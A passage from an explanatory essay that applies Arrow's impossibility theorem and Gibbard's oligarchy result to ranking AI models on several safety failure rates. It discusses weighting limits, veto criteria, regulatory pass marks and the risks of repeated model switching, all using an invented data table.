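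In the invented table, it leaves A, B and C unranked against each other. When D and the invented model E (5, 47 and 5 per cent) are included, it ranks B and C above D, and A above E, but leaves the other seven of the ten pairs unranked. With more criteria, it would usually rank even fewer pairs.

An evaluator can rank more pairs of models by limiting the severity weights. Suppose she accepts that no kind of failure counts more than twice as much as another. She then ranks one model above another only if its weighted total is lower for every set of weights within that limit. A, B and C now rank above D, and D ranks above E, so seven of the ten pairs are ranked and only the pairs among A, B and C are not. She still has to defend the factor of two. This rule uses the sizes of the failure rates, so it violates Arrow's independence condition, but it satisfies score independence.

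### Criteria with a veto

Suppose instead that the evaluator uses only the order of the models on each criterion, but must publish a verdict on every pair. She could declare a tie wherever the criteria disagree. In the invented data, A would tie with both B and D even though B ranks above D, so ties would no longer be transitive. Strict rankings would remain transitive, so if X ranked above Y and Y above Z, X would rank above Z.

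This weaker form of transitivity avoids a dictator, but at a price. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any such rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and Arrow's independence condition is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, some group of criteria has two powers:

- If every criterion in the group favours one model over another, that model ranks higher, whatever the remaining criteria show.
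- If any criterion in the group favours one model, the other can't rank above it.

The vetoes come from the same argument that produced a dictator in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Suppose harmful requests and deception are decisive together, but neither is decisive alone. B does better than C on both, so B ranks above C. A can't rank above C, because it beats C only on harmful requests. B can't rank above A, because it beats A only on deception. Full transitivity ruled this combination out, but now A can tie with both B and C. It must, since ranking C above A would put B above A, and ranking A above B would put A above C. Harmful requests has therefore blocked C from ranking above A, and deception has blocked A from ranking above B, each against the other two criteria. These vetoes extend to every pair of models in much the same way as a dictator's power does.

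Giving vetoes to fewer criteria settles more comparisons but neglects the remaining criteria. If all three criteria have vetoes, A, B and C all tie. If only harmful requests and deception have vetoes, B ranks above C, and would even if it broke a rule in every run. If only one criterion has a veto, that criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

A pass mark on deception gives that criterion a veto over approval, but only for models whose failure rate is too high. In an oligarchy, a criterion with a veto can stop one model from ranking above another because their failure rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

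### Who needs a full ranking

A regulator that decides which models companies may sell needs to know whether each one is safe enough. It doesn't need a ranking, and even a perfect one wouldn't show this, since the best of five models might still be dangerous. Pass marks suit this task. With a pass mark of 8.5 per cent, the regulator would reject both B and D, although B does better than D on every criterion. Ranking the two as tied would violate weak Pareto, but the regulator has only found that neither is acceptable.

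Engineers face similar limits, because a design that breaks government regulations can't go on the market. Scott and Antonsson offered this as one difference between engineering and voting, but Gaertner doubts that such limits make the criteria's rankings regular enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. The invented table supports this doubt, because with a pass mark of 12 per cent, A, B and C all pass and majority voting over them still produces a cycle. The regulator can ignore the cycle because its job ends once it has approved all three.

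A buyer usually needs one model, so the order of the rest matters little. A hospital can drop D and E from its list, because for each of them another model does better on every criterion, but it still has to choose among A, B and C. It could decide by price or judge which failures would harm its patients most. In science, Boyer-Kassem similarly distinguishes a researcher, who usually has to choose which theory to work on, from a university, which can teach two rival theories, and a funder, which can support both.

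Choosing models from a list instead of ranking them doesn't automatically avoid Arrow's theorem. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) studies rules that combine choices instead of rankings, and finds that the impossibility depends crucially on how consistent the choices must be. For example, one might require that a model chosen from a long list also be chosen from any shortened version of that list that includes it.

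Incomplete rankings can also mislead a buyer who chooses repeatedly. Suppose a hospital uses B and a supplier offers A. Neither is better on every criterion, so the hospital sees no objection to switching, and it switches. A year later the supplier offers D. Neither D nor A is better on every criterion, so the hospital switches again. It now has a model that does worse than B on all three criteria. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each new offer with every model it has used, including its current one.
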